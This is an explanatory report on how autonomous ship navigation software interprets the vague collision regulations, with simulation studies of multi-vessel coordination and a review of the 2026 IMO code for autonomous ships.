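The officers rejected nearly all the proposed numbers. Of the 223 officers, 208 preferred the existing text to the 15-degree turn, and 196 preferred it to the half-mile passing distance. For R​ules 16 and 17, 186 officers preferred the existing text in each case. Most officers, 178 of them, also preferred the old wording to a proposal that said exactly when a ship may depart from the rules. In their comments, many officers objected that the right distance depends on the location, the speed and type of ship, the weather and the traffic. Some thought that fixed numbers would cause more collisions.

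These majorities are large, but the officers were voting on particular numbers, some of which were poor choices. If A turned 15 degrees with 12 minutes left, the ships would pass 0.55 nautical miles apart, just over the proposed minimum. If A made the same turn with six minutes left, they would pass 0.28 nautical miles apart.

The survey's numbers for Rule 16 seem to come from a misunderstanding. Porathe quotes advice from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, that ships should *pass* 2 nautical miles apart in the open sea and 1 mile apart in restricted waters. The survey used these as the distances at which the give-way ship should *act*. If A waited until B was 2 miles away, it would have less than six minutes left and would need a 60-degree turn to pass even 1 mile from B. An officer could reasonably reject the 2-mile figure but accept a better one.

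A more general argument for vague wording is that ships, equipment and training change, and a regulation written in general terms can outlast those changes. Porathe argues that regulations that quantified every term would have to be very long and would still miss some situations. A vague standard also lets a court consider what a competent crew would have done in the circumstances, which can vary from place to place. An officer of a fast ferry between Sweden and Denmark told Porathe that the ferry kept out of the way of everything that moved because it was so fast and manoeuvrable. A rigid rule would forbid this habit whenever the ferry was the stand-on ship, although other crews in the area may well rely on the ferry giving way.

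The regulations' vague wording confuses people as well as programmers. Hannaford and colleagues cite a European project with about 1,500 participants that concluded that the regulations are hard to understand and apply. They also cite research that found experienced mariners understood the rules 15% better than inexperienced ones, which suggests that people learn much of the meaning on the job.

The word "early" works reasonably well among officers who have trained on similar material and watched many other ships give way. Two programs from different companies have no such common background unless someone builds it in. Porathe proposes keeping the regulations general and putting the numbers in the software. This gives programmers a place to start, but if every company chooses its own numbers, each ship may behave consistently and still surprise the others.

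### Thresholds, logic and learned behaviour

The simplest way to program the rules is to set thresholds. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, describe a planner that considers another ship only when the predicted time to the closest approach and the predicted distance at that point both fall below preset limits. For each such ship, the planner rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision. It then uses the COLREGs to choose which side to pass on, and selects the permitted velocity closest to the ship's intended velocity. If the other ship's position or speed is uncertain, the planner rules out a wider range of velocities. If no permitted velocity remains, the ship stops.

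In this design, "risk of collision" means whatever falls below the preset limits. In the example, a program with a 15-minute limit would already be responding to B, while one with a 10-minute limit would not respond for another two minutes.

Temporal logic is a formal language for expressing duties that unfold over time. It has operators such as "always" and "eventually within ten minutes", which let a computer check a ship's whole track against a rule. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula for the give-way ship that works roughly as follows. Once an encounter has lasted for a time *p*, the ship must carry out the required manoeuvre within a further time *m*, and the collision risk must be gone within 2*m* of that same point. The formula replaces the word "early" with *p* and *m*, but someone still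 has to choose their values. If *p* were one minute and *m* were three, and A detected the crossing with 12 minutes left, it would have to turn before 8 minutes were left and remove the risk before 5 were left.

*Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) also gives angles. Its monitor calls an encounter head-on when the other vessel is within 10 degrees of the bow, is pointing within 10 degrees of the opposite direction, and poses a risk of collision. A crossing covers bearings from 10 to 112.5 degrees to starboard. The conditions must hold continuously for a set period, to rule out momentary readings.

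Unlike ordinary thresholds, the monitor also accounts for uncertainty by working out the set of places where the other vessel might be and calculating the best and worst margins by which the conditions could hold across that set. If the worst margin fails and the best one passes, the result is close to a crew's doubt about which rule applies. A developer could then program "if in doubt, assume head-on" directly. Dietrich and colleagues found that the monitor detected risk better than existing measures in simulations and in experiments with small vessels in waves.

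Fuzzy logic replaces sharp thresholds with gradual ones. "The other ship is close" can be partly true, so 2 miles might count as 0.4 close and 1 mile as 0.9. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes work that uses this method to turn the ambiguous wording into a degree of avoidance. The ship's response can then increase smoothly instead of starting abruptly at a threshold. These values still depend on somebody's judgement of what "close" means, and another ship's crew can find them harder to guess than a single number.

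Developers can also train a program by trial and error, rewarding safe behaviour. In *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a program trained this way turned to starboard reliably when another ship approached within 5 degrees of dead ahead, and usually passed behind crossing ships. But when the other ship came from more than 45 degrees off the bow, the program crossed ahead of it, with a good margin. According to the study, the duty to "keep well clear" is ambiguous in such cases. Rule 15 discourages passing ahead only "if the circumstances of the case admit". B's crew would see the give-way ship crossing ahead of them and could not tell whether it had calculated a safe margin or had failed to notice them.

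Porathe suggests learning the local meaning of "early" from transponder records, which show how much space ships in an area normally keep around themselves. The program would then behave as local crews expect, but it would also copy their bad habits. Porathe notes that local custom is sometimes quite contrary to the COLREGs.

### A duty of care as a formula for cars

Developers of driverless cars have tried to make a similarly vague legal standard exact. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas meant to capture the duty of care that one driver owes another. The best known gives the minimum gap between a car and the car in front:

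*d* = *vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* is the front car's. The formula is based on the case where the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate *B*. The rear car takes a time *r* to respond, accelerating at a rate *a* in the worst case, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

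Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), with a response time of half a second, a worst-case acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. The gap between them must be at least 40 metres. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6, the required gap falls to 22 metres.

The formula still requires judgement, as the second result shows, but moves it into a few parameters that a regulator can publish and every manufacturer can use. A car that is too close must respond in a defined way, such as braking at a rate of at least *b*. If every car does so and the assumed limits hold, no car will hit the one in front. The scheme also has a counterpart to the last stage of Rule 17, because a car with right of way must still avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

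A ship could use the same kind of reasoning. If ships of equal speed must pass at least 1 nautical mile apart, and the give-way ship will turn by 30 degrees, it has to act while they are at least 3.9 miles apart, which in the example is with about 11 minutes left. Turning this into a general rule would be harder than it is for cars, because cars in a lane move mainly in one dimension and have good brakes. Ships can approach from any direction, differ enormously in how they turn, and may have another ship or a sandbank on the side they need to turn towards. With three or more ships, a manoeuvre that is safe for one pair can endanger another.

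### When two reasonable readings collide

Suppose now that A is heading north and B is heading south, each at 15 knots. B is 4 nautical miles further north, and its track lies half a mile east of A's. Each ship therefore has the other about 7 degrees off its starboard bow. If both hold their courses, they will pass starboard to starboard in eight minutes, half a mile apart.

A's program requires a mile of clearance and uses a 10-degree head-on sector. It classifies the meeting as head-on with a risk of collision, so it turns A to starboard, across B's bow. B's program uses half a mile as its safe distance and holds course. The table gives the closest distances if any turns happen at once.

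| A | B | Closest distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 0.50 |
| Turns 15 degrees to starboard | Turns 15 degrees to starboard | 0.55 |
| Turns 15 degrees to starboard | Holds | 0.03 |
| Turns 30 degrees to starboard | Holds | 0.55 |
| Turns 30 degrees to starboard | Turns 15 degrees to port | 0.03 |

Either reading is safe if both crews share it. If only A turns, by 15 degrees, the ships' centres pass within about 50 metres of each other, which for large ships is a collision or very nearly one. The survey gave that same angle as a minimum for a clear manoeuvre. A 30-degree turn would be safe if B held its course. But if B's crew wanted more room on the starboard side and turned 15 degrees to port, the ships would be back on course to collide.

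Something like this last case happened in 1956, when the Italian liner *Andrea Doria* collided with the Swedish ship *Stockholm* and sank. The *Andrea Doria*'s officers planned to pass starboard to starboard and turned to port to widen the gap, while the *Stockholm* turned to starboard to pass port to port. Porathe calls it the best known of the "radar assisted" accidents that led to new rules in 1960 for using radar in fog.

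B has eight minutes to notice A's turn. A competent officer would see that A's bearing had stopped changing, assume a head-on meeting and turn to starboard, but a program with sharp boundaries might not. If B used the angles from Dietrich and colleagues' experiments and treated its readings as exact, A's bearing would be too close to B's bow to count as crossing. After its 15-degree turn, A's heading would also be too far from the opposite of B's to count as head-on. B's program would find neither condition true while the two ships headed for each other. The COLREGs cover this gap by requiring a ship in doubt to assume a head-on meeting, but a program that compares a number with a limit cannot apply that rule unless its developers define what counts as doubt.

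B could even pass a formal test of compliance. Müller and colleagues explain that a formula of the form "if there is an encounter, then manoeuvre" is satisfied automatically when there is no encounter. A ship that fails to recognise an encounter therefore complies with the rule as its own program defines it. An investigator who checked A and B against their own formulas would find no violation, so any useful test of compliance needs one definition of an encounter for both ships.

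Human crews also apply the wrong rule when they misjudge what another ship intends. Porathe recounts a collision in the English Channel between a bulk carrier and the *St. Germain*, a ferry sailing from Dunkirk to Dover. The ferry was turning slowly to port because its captain meant to follow the edge of the traffic lanes and cross them at a clearer place. The carrier's pilot recognised the ferry on radar and assumed it would cross ahead, which would have made the carrier the give-way ship. The pilot therefore began a series of small turns to starboard, although the rules require substantial action. The ferry kept turning to port, and the ships collided. The ferry sank and several passengers died.

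Even with a 15-degree minimum or a precise head-on sector, the pilot would not have known where the ferry was going. Porathe therefore wants ships to broadcast their planned routes. In a 2014 simulator study, 11 bridge officers, pilots and other maritime professionals from Britain, Sweden and Denmark tried such a system in a busy estuary and were broadly positive about it. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from a small group's opinion of a display how many collisions it would prevent.

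### What the simulations have tested

The largest of these simulation studies suggests that ships can avoid collisions when they share an interpretation of the rules. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025) built a simulated ship that recognises crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters from formal definitions and then plots a route that complies with the rules. They tested it in 4,049 critical traffic scenarios. When every ship in the traffic used this model, none collided and about 97% reached their destinations.

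The study found no collisions when every ship used the model, but this finding does not extend to its tests of mixed traffic, in which some ships followed recorded or deliberately dangerous tracks. Ships using the model all had the same limit between a head-on meeting and a crossing. Krasowski and colleagues report that developers usually set this limit at 5 or 10 degrees. In the starboard-to-starboard example, a ship 7 degrees off the bow would be crossing under the 5-degree limit but meeting head-on under the 10-degree limit.

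The model also leaves out the stand-on ship's last-minute manoeuvre, on the grounds that it is unnecessary if all vessels follow the other rules. That is reasonable for simulating orderly traffic, but the tests therefore provide little evidence about the part of Rule 17 that matters most when the other ship misreads or ignores the situation.

Krasowski and colleagues describe two common ways of testing navigation programs. Some developers put one program among ships that sail straight ahead or replay recorded tracks, so the other ships never respond to it. Others let the same program steer every ship. A program can do well in both kinds of test without meeting a ship that responds according to a different reading of the rules. The driving models in Hammond and colleagues' work disagreed in this way, but on simulated roads.

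Müller and colleagues come closer with a method that searches for movements of a second ship that make the program under training break a traffic rule, then adds those scenarios to the training. Programs trained this way complied more consistently than those trained the ordinary way. The second ship must obey the rules, so that any violation is the trained program's fault. But both ships' duties come from the same set of formal definitions. To measure the risk in the starboard-to-starboard example, the search would have to give the second ship a different head-on sector or a different safe distance, and count collisions as well as violations.

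## When three or more vessels meet and their duties conflict

The collision regulations describe crossing, head-on and overtaking as encounters between two vessels, as Dietrich and colleagues note. A vessel that meets two others at once therefore has a separate duty towards each, and these duties can conflict.

Ships A and B from the earlier crossing are both travelling at 15 knots, with A heading north and B heading west towards the same point. A third ship, C, is now overtaking A at 18 knots, half a nautical mile to A's right and a third of a mile behind. A must hold its course and speed because C is overtaking it, but it must also give way to B, which is on A's starboard side. If A turns 30 degrees to starboard for B while C holds its course, A and C collide four minutes later. If A holds its course for C, and B holds too, A and B collide after 12 minutes.

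The three vessels can avoid a collision if C helps. If A and C both turn 30 degrees to starboard now, they stay about 0.6 miles apart and each passes more than a mile from B. But A still breaks its duty to hold course for C.

Three ships can face the same conflict of duties without any overtaking. Suppose they approach one point from directions 120 degrees apart. Each has one ship 30 degrees off its starboard bow and another 30 degrees off its port bow, so each must turn for the first and hold its course for the second. Rule 2 puts avoiding immediate danger above strict compliance, but the regulations don't specify which of the conflicting duties a ship should break.

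### A three-ship collision in the English Channel

Before dawn on 14 December 2002, the container ship *Kariba* was heading west through fog at about 16 knots. The car carrier *Tricolor* was overtaking it at 17.9 knots, about half a mile off the *Kariba*'s starboard side. A third ship, the *Clary*, was coming from the south on a collision course with the *Kariba*. According to *Otal Investments, Ltd. v. M.V. Clary* (2007), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the *Kariba*'s captain expected the *Clary* to pass behind. When the *Clary* did not turn, the captain ordered a turn of 10 degrees to starboard, then another 20, and then saw the *Tricolor*'s lights. The *Kariba* hit the *Tricolor*, which sank, but no one died.

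This case differs from the example above in that the *Clary* came from port and no ship has a stand-on duty in fog. But the *Kariba* had the same practical problem, because the obvious turn away from one ship led into another.

The *Kariba*'s side argued that a meeting of three ships was a special circumstance that excused its turn. The courts disagreed, since it is not unusual for three ships to reach a junction of traffic lanes together, and the *Kariba* still had several minutes to slow down. The courts also rejected the reply, which Austin reports in *The Tricolor/Kariba/Clary Incident*, that slowing might have put the *Kariba* back on a collision course if the *Clary* had then turned as expected.

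The Second Circuit also faulted the *Tricolor*. An overtaking ship must leave enough room for the other ship's reasonably predictable adjustments, and the *Tricolor*'s captain knew that the *Kariba* and the *Clary* were on a collision course. In *Otal Investments, Ltd. v. M.V. Tricolor* (2012), the court upheld an allocation of 63% of the blame to the *Kariba*, 20% to the *Clary* and 17% to the *Tricolor*.

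On this reading, C should expect A to turn for B and should stay far enough away to give A room. That helps, but C still has to guess when A will turn and how sharply.

### Ranking some duties and leaving others unranked

Many programs resolve such conflicts by prioritizing giving way over standing on. The simulated ships of Krasowski and colleagues respond to whichever conflict they detect first. Either method may work, but a ship has no way to determine which one another owner's ship uses.

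*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that makes the priorities public. The method first turns each duty into a score. A vessel has three scores for every other vessel in the encounter: one for avoiding a collision, one for giving way and one for standing on. A score is zero if the vessel complies and negative if it doesn't, and worse violations score lower. The collision score, for example, is minus the speed at which the two vessels strike each other, so a right-angle collision between A and B would score about −21 in knots. Because no score goes above zero, a vessel that already complies gains nothing from a larger margin and is free to pursue its own aims.

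The law then gives a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some items unranked relative to each other. Avoiding collisions ranks above both giving way and standing on, but the law ranks neither of those above the other. It also does not rank avoiding a collision with one vessel above avoiding a collision with another.

A vessel prefers plan X to plan Y if X does better on at least one requirement, and every requirement on which X does worse ranks below one on which it does better. Suppose C has turned away, so A can safely turn to give way to B. Turning breaks A's duty to C, but holding course leads to a collision with B. Turning is better because avoiding a collision outranks the duty to C. Now suppose B has also turned away, so A can safely either turn or hold course. Holding course breaks A's duty to B, and turning breaks its duty to C. The law does not rank these duties, so A may choose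 either plan.

Leaving two duties unranked is different from calling them equal. If they were equal, a large gain on one could make up for a small loss on the other. Many planners allow this trade by multiplying each objective by a weight and adding the results. The developer must then decide how much standing on matters relative to giving way, and a small change to one weight can alter the ship's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

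### Why private aims can only remove outcomes

Each vessel's best choice depends on what the others do, so the method looks for equilibria. An outcome, meaning one route for each vessel, is a lawful equilibrium if no vessel could switch to a route with a higher legal ranking while the others keep theirs. "Lawful" therefore means that each vessel breaks the rules as little as it can, given the others' routes. If the duties don't conflict, it means full compliance.

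Owners also care about things the law doesn't cover, such as arriving quickly. The method lets them add these aims below the legal scores, where the aims only break ties. An owner may also rank two duties that the law does not rank, or combine them into one score, but may not reverse a legal priority.

Private aims ranked below the law can remove equilibria but cannot add any, so they never make an unlawful outcome stable. If an outcome fails the legal test because A has a more lawful route available, A will still prefer that route however much time its owner wants to save, and the outcome will still fail. But an outcome that passed the legal test may now fail if A has an equally lawful route that is shorter.

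The same reasoning applies when a regulator fills a gap in the ranking. When Lercher and colleagues added the COLREGs' ranking of vessel types to a version of the three-vessel triangle in which one vessel was fishing, the number of lawful equilibria fell from 92 to 50. In all 42 that disappeared, a vessel under power had failed to give way to the fishing vessel. If a regulator adds priorities that contradict existing ones, the old and new priorities form a loop, which shows exactly where the contradiction lies.

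The proof does not guarantee that any equilibrium will be left once every owner has added its aims. Some always remained in the tests.

### Belief play and successive best responses

Several equilibria usually remain, and the vessels must all pick the same one. They could do this easily if they knew one another's aims, but owners may want to keep those private. Lercher and colleagues offer two procedures in which the vessels exchange only proposed sets of routes.

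In *belief play*, each vessel knows which routes the others could take and what the law requires of them, but not their other aims. It broadcasts a list of every outcome that would be an equilibrium given its own real aims and the others' legal duties. In effect, these are the outcomes that it would accept and that the others could lawfully accept. The vessels then keep only the outcomes on every list and choose the one with the best public score. The score adds up collision severity first and then violations of other duties, and a fixed rule settles ties.

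Any outcome on every list must be a real equilibrium, because each vessel has checked it against its own aims. Every real equilibrium will be on all the completed lists, because no vessel has assumed that another has aims the other lacks. If time runs out before the lists are complete, the vessels can safely use any outcome already on all of them. If there is none, they can fall back on any listed outcome, which will be lawful, though some vessel may have reason to depart from it.

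In the less demanding procedure, each vessel contributes a route to a joint plan. The vessels then take turns replacing their own routes with their best responses to the others' routes. When a full round produces no change, no vessel can do better by changing only its own route, so the plan is an equilibrium. The vessels don't need to know each other's options or aims. But the procedure may never end, and the equilibrium it reaches depends on the initial plan, so it may be a poor one.

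### Results from seven simulated encounters

Lercher and colleagues simulated seven encounters between two, three or four vessels, including the triangle, the conflict between overtaking and crossing, and two layouts with four vessels. Each vessel had a fixed list of routes and speeds that it could physically follow, and a computer checked every combination.

In the triangle, 102 outcomes were lawful equilibria. Once the vessels added their private aims of reaching their goals and keeping their trips short, 17 remained. The number fell to 11 when one vessel also ranked giving way above standing on, and to 6 when another adopted the opposite ranking.

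No vessels collided in any of the chosen outcomes. In the triangle, all three vessels turned to starboard, which fulfilled their duties to give way but broke their stand-on duties to hold course. In the overtaking conflict, the vessels fulfilled every duty to give way but broke two stand-on duties, including the overtaken vessel's duty to the faster ship. In the hardest encounter, four vessels, including a fishing vessel and a sailing vessel, broke five duties.

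The vessels broke 13 duties across the seven encounters, and an audit classed all 13 as "forced". A breach is forced if, given the others' routes, the vessel could not have done better on that duty without doing worse on something that the law ranks higher or does not rank against it. This result follows from the definition of an equilibrium, because a vessel that could have done better without that trade-off would have preferred to. The audit is mainly useful for identifying which duties were in conflict, which an investigator can check.

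The two procedures needed very different numbers of messages. In the triangle, belief play took 159 messages, while a single run of best responses took about 11 on average. But a single run often missed the best equilibrium, so Lercher and colleagues also tried 5, 10 and 20 runs from different starting plans. The last column of the table shows the average number of messages per run multiplied by the number of runs.

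| Encounter | Messages, belief play | Messages, one best-response run | Runs that found the best outcome | Messages for those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, 3 vessels | 159 | 11.4 | 5 | About 57 |
| Overtaking and crossing, 3 vessels | 22 | 11.4 | 10 | About 114 |
| Mixed vessel types, 4 vessels | 124 | 17.6 | 10 | About 176 |
| Second four-vessel layout | 271 | 16.8 | Not found in 20 | More than 336 |

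The less demanding procedure keeps its advantage if the vessels will accept any lawful equilibrium. If they want the best one, it had the advantage only in the triangle, although 20 runs came very close to the best outcome in the last encounter.

### Vessels that ignore the plan

Lercher and colleagues also tested whether an investigator could identify a *defector*, a vessel that breaks a shared rule although it could have complied. In four trials, one vessel sailed straight for its goal at full speed while the others responded lawfully. The investigator checks whether the vessel had a more lawful route available, given what the others did. This requires knowing only the public rules and the routes, not anyone's private aims.

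In three of the four trials, the test flagged the vessel that ran straight for its goal. In the fourth, that vessel was the stand-on vessel towards both of the others, so the law required it to hold its course, and the procedure would have produced the same route. The test correctly cleared it, even though its program did not take the rules into account and would also have held course if it had been the give-way vessel.

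A vessel can also exploit the system lawfully. If several lawful equilibria exist, it can commit early to a lawful route and so lead the others to the equilibrium it prefers. Lercher and colleagues leave this problem open.

In belief play, a vessel could cheat in a way that is harder to detect, by omitting from its list every outcome in which it makes a long detour. The others would then choose from the remaining outcomes, and nobody could prove that the vessel had lied, because its aims are private. Its final route would be lawful, so the defector test would not flag it. The guarantees hold only if every vessel follows the procedure and reports its list honestly.

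### What stands between the method and real ships

In the simulations, each vessel commits to its whole route before the encounter begins. Real crews revise their plans as they go, and the agreed routes would be out of date if an unexpected fourth ship appeared. Lercher and colleagues want to solve the game repeatedly during an encounter, but this requires much faster computation.

Computing speed is a problem because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added vessel. In the triangle, 41 options per vessel made 68,921 combinations. A fourth vessel with 41 options would raise the total to 2.8 million. The four-vessel tests had at most 164,934 combinations, equivalent to about 20 options per vessel. A short list of options also affects the verdicts, since a violation that looks unavoidable may be avoidable by a route missing from the list.

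The vessels must also share a public score and tie-break, the formulas for each duty and a working communication channel. Voice radio is a poor candidate. Nobody used it in the 15 minutes before the *Kariba* hit the *Tricolor*, and Austin notes that maritime authorities in Britain and Singapore have warned against relying on it to avoid collisions. In busy waters, a crew may not know which ship is answering. Zhang and colleagues note that ships could send one another their planned routes as digital data over the same radio band. They also describe a messaging algorithm that produced unambiguous solutions in simulations where the COLREGs allowed more than one reading.

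### Planning for the others without asking them

A vessel can also try to coordinate without exchanging plans, by predicting what the others will do. In *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*, Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested this approach on simulated stretches of Amsterdam's canals, also in October 2026.

Each boat observes the others' positions and velocities and estimates where they are going by extending their current motion. Its planner then simulates 1,000 or 2,000 ways all the boats could move over the next ten seconds. It penalises collisions, slow progress and violations of two rules, one for head-on meetings and one for crossings. It uses the better-scoring samples to form a plan for every boat, carries out the first tenth of a second of its own boat's part, and starts again. The samples always include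 braking and going slowly, so the planner always evaluates yielding.

The study compared several versions. In one, a single computer controlled all the boats. In another, each boat planned separately but sent the others its next goal. In a third, the boats sent no goals or plans. A simpler version planned around the other boats as if they would hold their course. For encounters between two boats, the study also included results from an older planner.

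| Planner | Two boats: runs completed, of 200 | Four boats: runs completed, of 60 | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central computer | 200 | 60 | 0 |
| Joint planning, goals shared | 200 | 60 | 0 |
| Joint planning, goals guessed | 200 | 60 | 3 |
| Others assumed to hold course | 190 | 42 | 171 |
| Older planner | 126 | Not tested | 42 |

The versions that planned jointly completed all 780 of their runs without a collision or deadlock. In the version where each boat assumed the others would hold their course, 18 of the 60 four-boat runs ended in a collision or deadlock. In a quarter of that version's head-on meetings, both boats turned left, although the rule requires both to turn right. Joint planning avoids this because each planner looks for a pair of movements that complies with the rule.

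Guessing each other's goals slows boats down in tight spaces. In the Herengracht, a narrow canal, four boats took 56 seconds on average to reach their goals when they guessed and 41 seconds when they shared them. The boats guessed by extending each other's current motion, which gives the wrong answer when a boat is dodging another and not moving towards its real goal. In the wider Prinsengracht, sharing goals made almost no difference.

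Trevisan and colleagues also tested the planner outdoors with two boats, each 90 centimetres long. The boats completed ten head-on and ten crossing encounters without a collision or a rule violation. They sent each other their positions and velocities by WiFi instead of detecting each other with sensors. These trials show that the method works despite wind, waves and imperfect position estimates, at least for two boats moving no faster than 0.3 metres a second.

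The canal planner uses weights of the kind that Lercher and colleagues criticise. In the simulations, the penalty for each tenth of a second is 2,000 points for a collision and 100 for a rule violation. A tenth of a second of collision therefore counts as much as two seconds of breaking a rule. The planner never accepted a collision to avoid a longer rule violation in the joint-planning runs, but its design allows this. Ranking collision avoidance above rule compliance would prevent it.

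Computing time also limits the planner. It is meant to update ten times a second, or every 100 milliseconds, but planning for four boats took 172 milliseconds on average.

As in the open-sea tests, where one program steered every ship, the good results depend on every boat using the same penalties and the same model of how a boat moves. Boats from rival companies could differ on both. Trevisan and colleagues report that in their earlier work, when a human-piloted boat disregarded the rules, the planner stopped its own boat and waited for the other to pass. A small boat in a canal can do that, but the largest ship in Lercher and colleagues' simulations would need six and a half minutes and almost a kilometre to stop from 5 metres a second, even slowing as hard as it could.

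## What the 2026 code for autonomous ships requires

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code. The Code applies to cargo ships on which autonomous or remotely operated systems support or replace the work of a crew on board, including ships that still have a full crew. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) gives the lower size limit as 500 gross tonnage, though the IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships where practicable.

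The Code is voluntary, so its requirements are in effect conditions for a certificate. The country that registers the ship (the flag state), or an organisation acting for it, reviews the design, checks the test results and issues the certificate. Overall, the ship must be as safe as a conventional ship is expected to be, but the Code does not define that level with an accident rate or other figure.

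### The same rules as other ships

The Code requires autonomous ships to comply with the COLREGs. A ship's decisions to change course or speed must be "timely", and its manoeuvres must not create a new situation with an "intolerable risk" to another ship. The Code gives no number for "timely" and defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable. It adds these two vague terms without clarifying those already in the COLREGs. It also does not specify whether a ship visible in a thermal image is "in sight".

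The Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ships, so having nobody on board does not entitle a ship to the right of way. An autonomous ship whose steering fails can still count as a vessel that has lost the ability to manoeuvre, as a crewed ship would. The Code also does not require autonomous ships to always keep clear of conventional ones. In the crossing example, A's crew can work out its duty to B without knowing who or what is steering B.

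### The operational envelope and fallback states

Each ship must have an *operational envelope*, a description of its capabilities and limits. The limits can cover wind, waves, visibility, location, the link to shore and traffic. One example of a traffic limit in the Code is a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. A ship that leaves its envelope must enter a *fallback state*, which its designers defined in advance. The table shows how this might work for an imaginary ship with a limit of ten other ships within six nautical miles.

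| Condition | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Eight ships are nearby and everything works | The ship carries on |
| Degraded state | A camera fails, but the other sensors are good enough | The ship carries on within its envelope |
| Fallback state | An eleventh ship comes within six miles | The ship slows down and a remote operator takes over |
| Contingency plan | The ship cannot slow down | The operator warns nearby ships and calls for a tug |

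An autonomous ship can leave its envelope just because other ships come near, and their crews may not expect its response. Suppose B, the stand-on ship in the crossing example, is autonomous. With six minutes left, A turns 30 degrees to starboard to pass behind B, which should leave 0.55 nautical miles between them. At the same moment, B enters a fallback state and slows from 15 knots to 5.5. If B could slow down instantly, the ships would be on course to collide about seven minutes later. A's crew has time to turn further, but only if it notices that B is slowing down.

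Under the Code, a fallback response must avoid harm to other ships, so a careful flag state might reject this one. But slowing down is the safest response in many other encounters, and designers cannot foresee what every nearby ship will be doing. Warning those ships would help, but the Code has no general requirement to do so. It only requires that the ship be able to notify its own crew and remote operators that it is entering a fallback state. The closest requirement applies to security incidents, when the ship's systems must provide enough information to keep other ships safe.

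In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, an October 2026 article from IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, Liam Talbot describes fallback as possibly the most complex part of the Code. Engineers still have to decide which measurements mark the edge of the envelope, how a ship can detect that it is nearing that edge, and what evidence would show that its fallback is safe. Talbot thinks the IMO was right to set goals and leave the technical solutions open, because the technology is changing quickly and ships vary so much. The risk is that each operator, supplier and regulator will interpret the goals differently.

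### A human master and a record of decisions

A human master must be responsible for the ship at all times and must have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre on shore, but must be on board if anyone else is. The controls for overriding the navigation system must be simple, work independently of that system and take effect immediately. The master must approve the voyage plan before the system can use it.

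A master who can intervene may still do so too late. The Code requires "ample time" for a person to understand the situation and take control, but sets no minimum. Suppose A is the autonomous ship and its remote operator receives an alert with six minutes left. An immediate turn of 56 degrees would let the ships pass a mile apart. If the operator first needs three minutes to understand what is happening, the turn has to be 141 degrees. Operators may also have little attention to spare for each ship, because one centre can run several. Flag states must approve the centre's staffing plan, but the Code sets no limit on how many crewless ships one master may be responsible for.

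The ship's systems must store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its operation and its automated decisions. Investigators can request these logs and could use them to check whether B's program recognised an encounter, which is hard to tell from B's track. But the Code doesn't require manufacturers to define or record an encounter in the same way, so comparing the logs of two ships may be difficult.

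### No procedure for agreeing on a manoeuvre

The MASS Code contains no protocol for two ships to agree on what each will do. Its chapter on connectivity covers the link between a ship and its remote operations centre. That link must keep its full capacity after any single failure, and urgent data must take priority if capacity falls. If the link fails, the ship may have to enter a fallback state.

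The Code gives a navigation program no standard way to propose a manoeuvre to another ship or accept one. One sentence covers interoperability in general: "Compatibility and interoperability with systems, devices, applications, and technologies should be ensured." It specifies no message format and does not mention other ships. An annex lists communication with other ships among the factors that may limit where a ship can operate. Remote operations centres must be able to communicate with third parties, such as ports, pilots and traffic services. A remote operator could presumably call another ship by radio, as a crew would.

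There are reasons for this omission. The COLREGs allow ships to avoid one another without exchanging messages, and a protocol that only machines could use would exclude most of the ships at sea. The IMO might also have chosen badly if it had prescribed a protocol before anyone had much experience with one. Even so, IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records some governments' view that the Code does not deal sufficiently with connectivity and network governance, and that the IMO needs to analyse network capacity.

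The testing requirements have a related gap, since the test plan need not include encounters with ships that run another company's program. Developers must test the full-size ship even if they also run simulations, and their plan must consider faults, unexpected inputs and fallback states. A flag state could ask for tests with other companies' programs. Without them, a ship could receive its certificate before anyone discovers that its definition of "head-on" conflicts with another manufacturer's.

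### What the VHF data exchange system could carry

At the same session, the IMO adopted performance standards for the VHF data exchange system (VDES), a radio system that could carry messages between ships. VDES includes the automatic identification system (AIS), the transponders that ships already use to broadcast their identity and position. VDES adds a channel for standard short messages, a faster data link to nearby ships and the shore, and a satellite link. Position reports and safety information take priority over everything else.

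*Japan Coast Guard's VHF Data Exchange System (VDES)* (2023) lists the standard international messages, including one that broadcasts a ship's route to everyone nearby and another that sends it to a particular recipient. The *St. Germain*, a ferry that sank after a pilot misjudged where it was going, could have used the broadcast message to show that it meant to follow the edge of the traffic lanes. Crews now have to ask about each other's plans. According to ACCSEAS's *Service Description*, from a North Sea shipping project, they often ask "What is your intention?" over the radio, and it is even worse when crews in doubt guess instead of asking.

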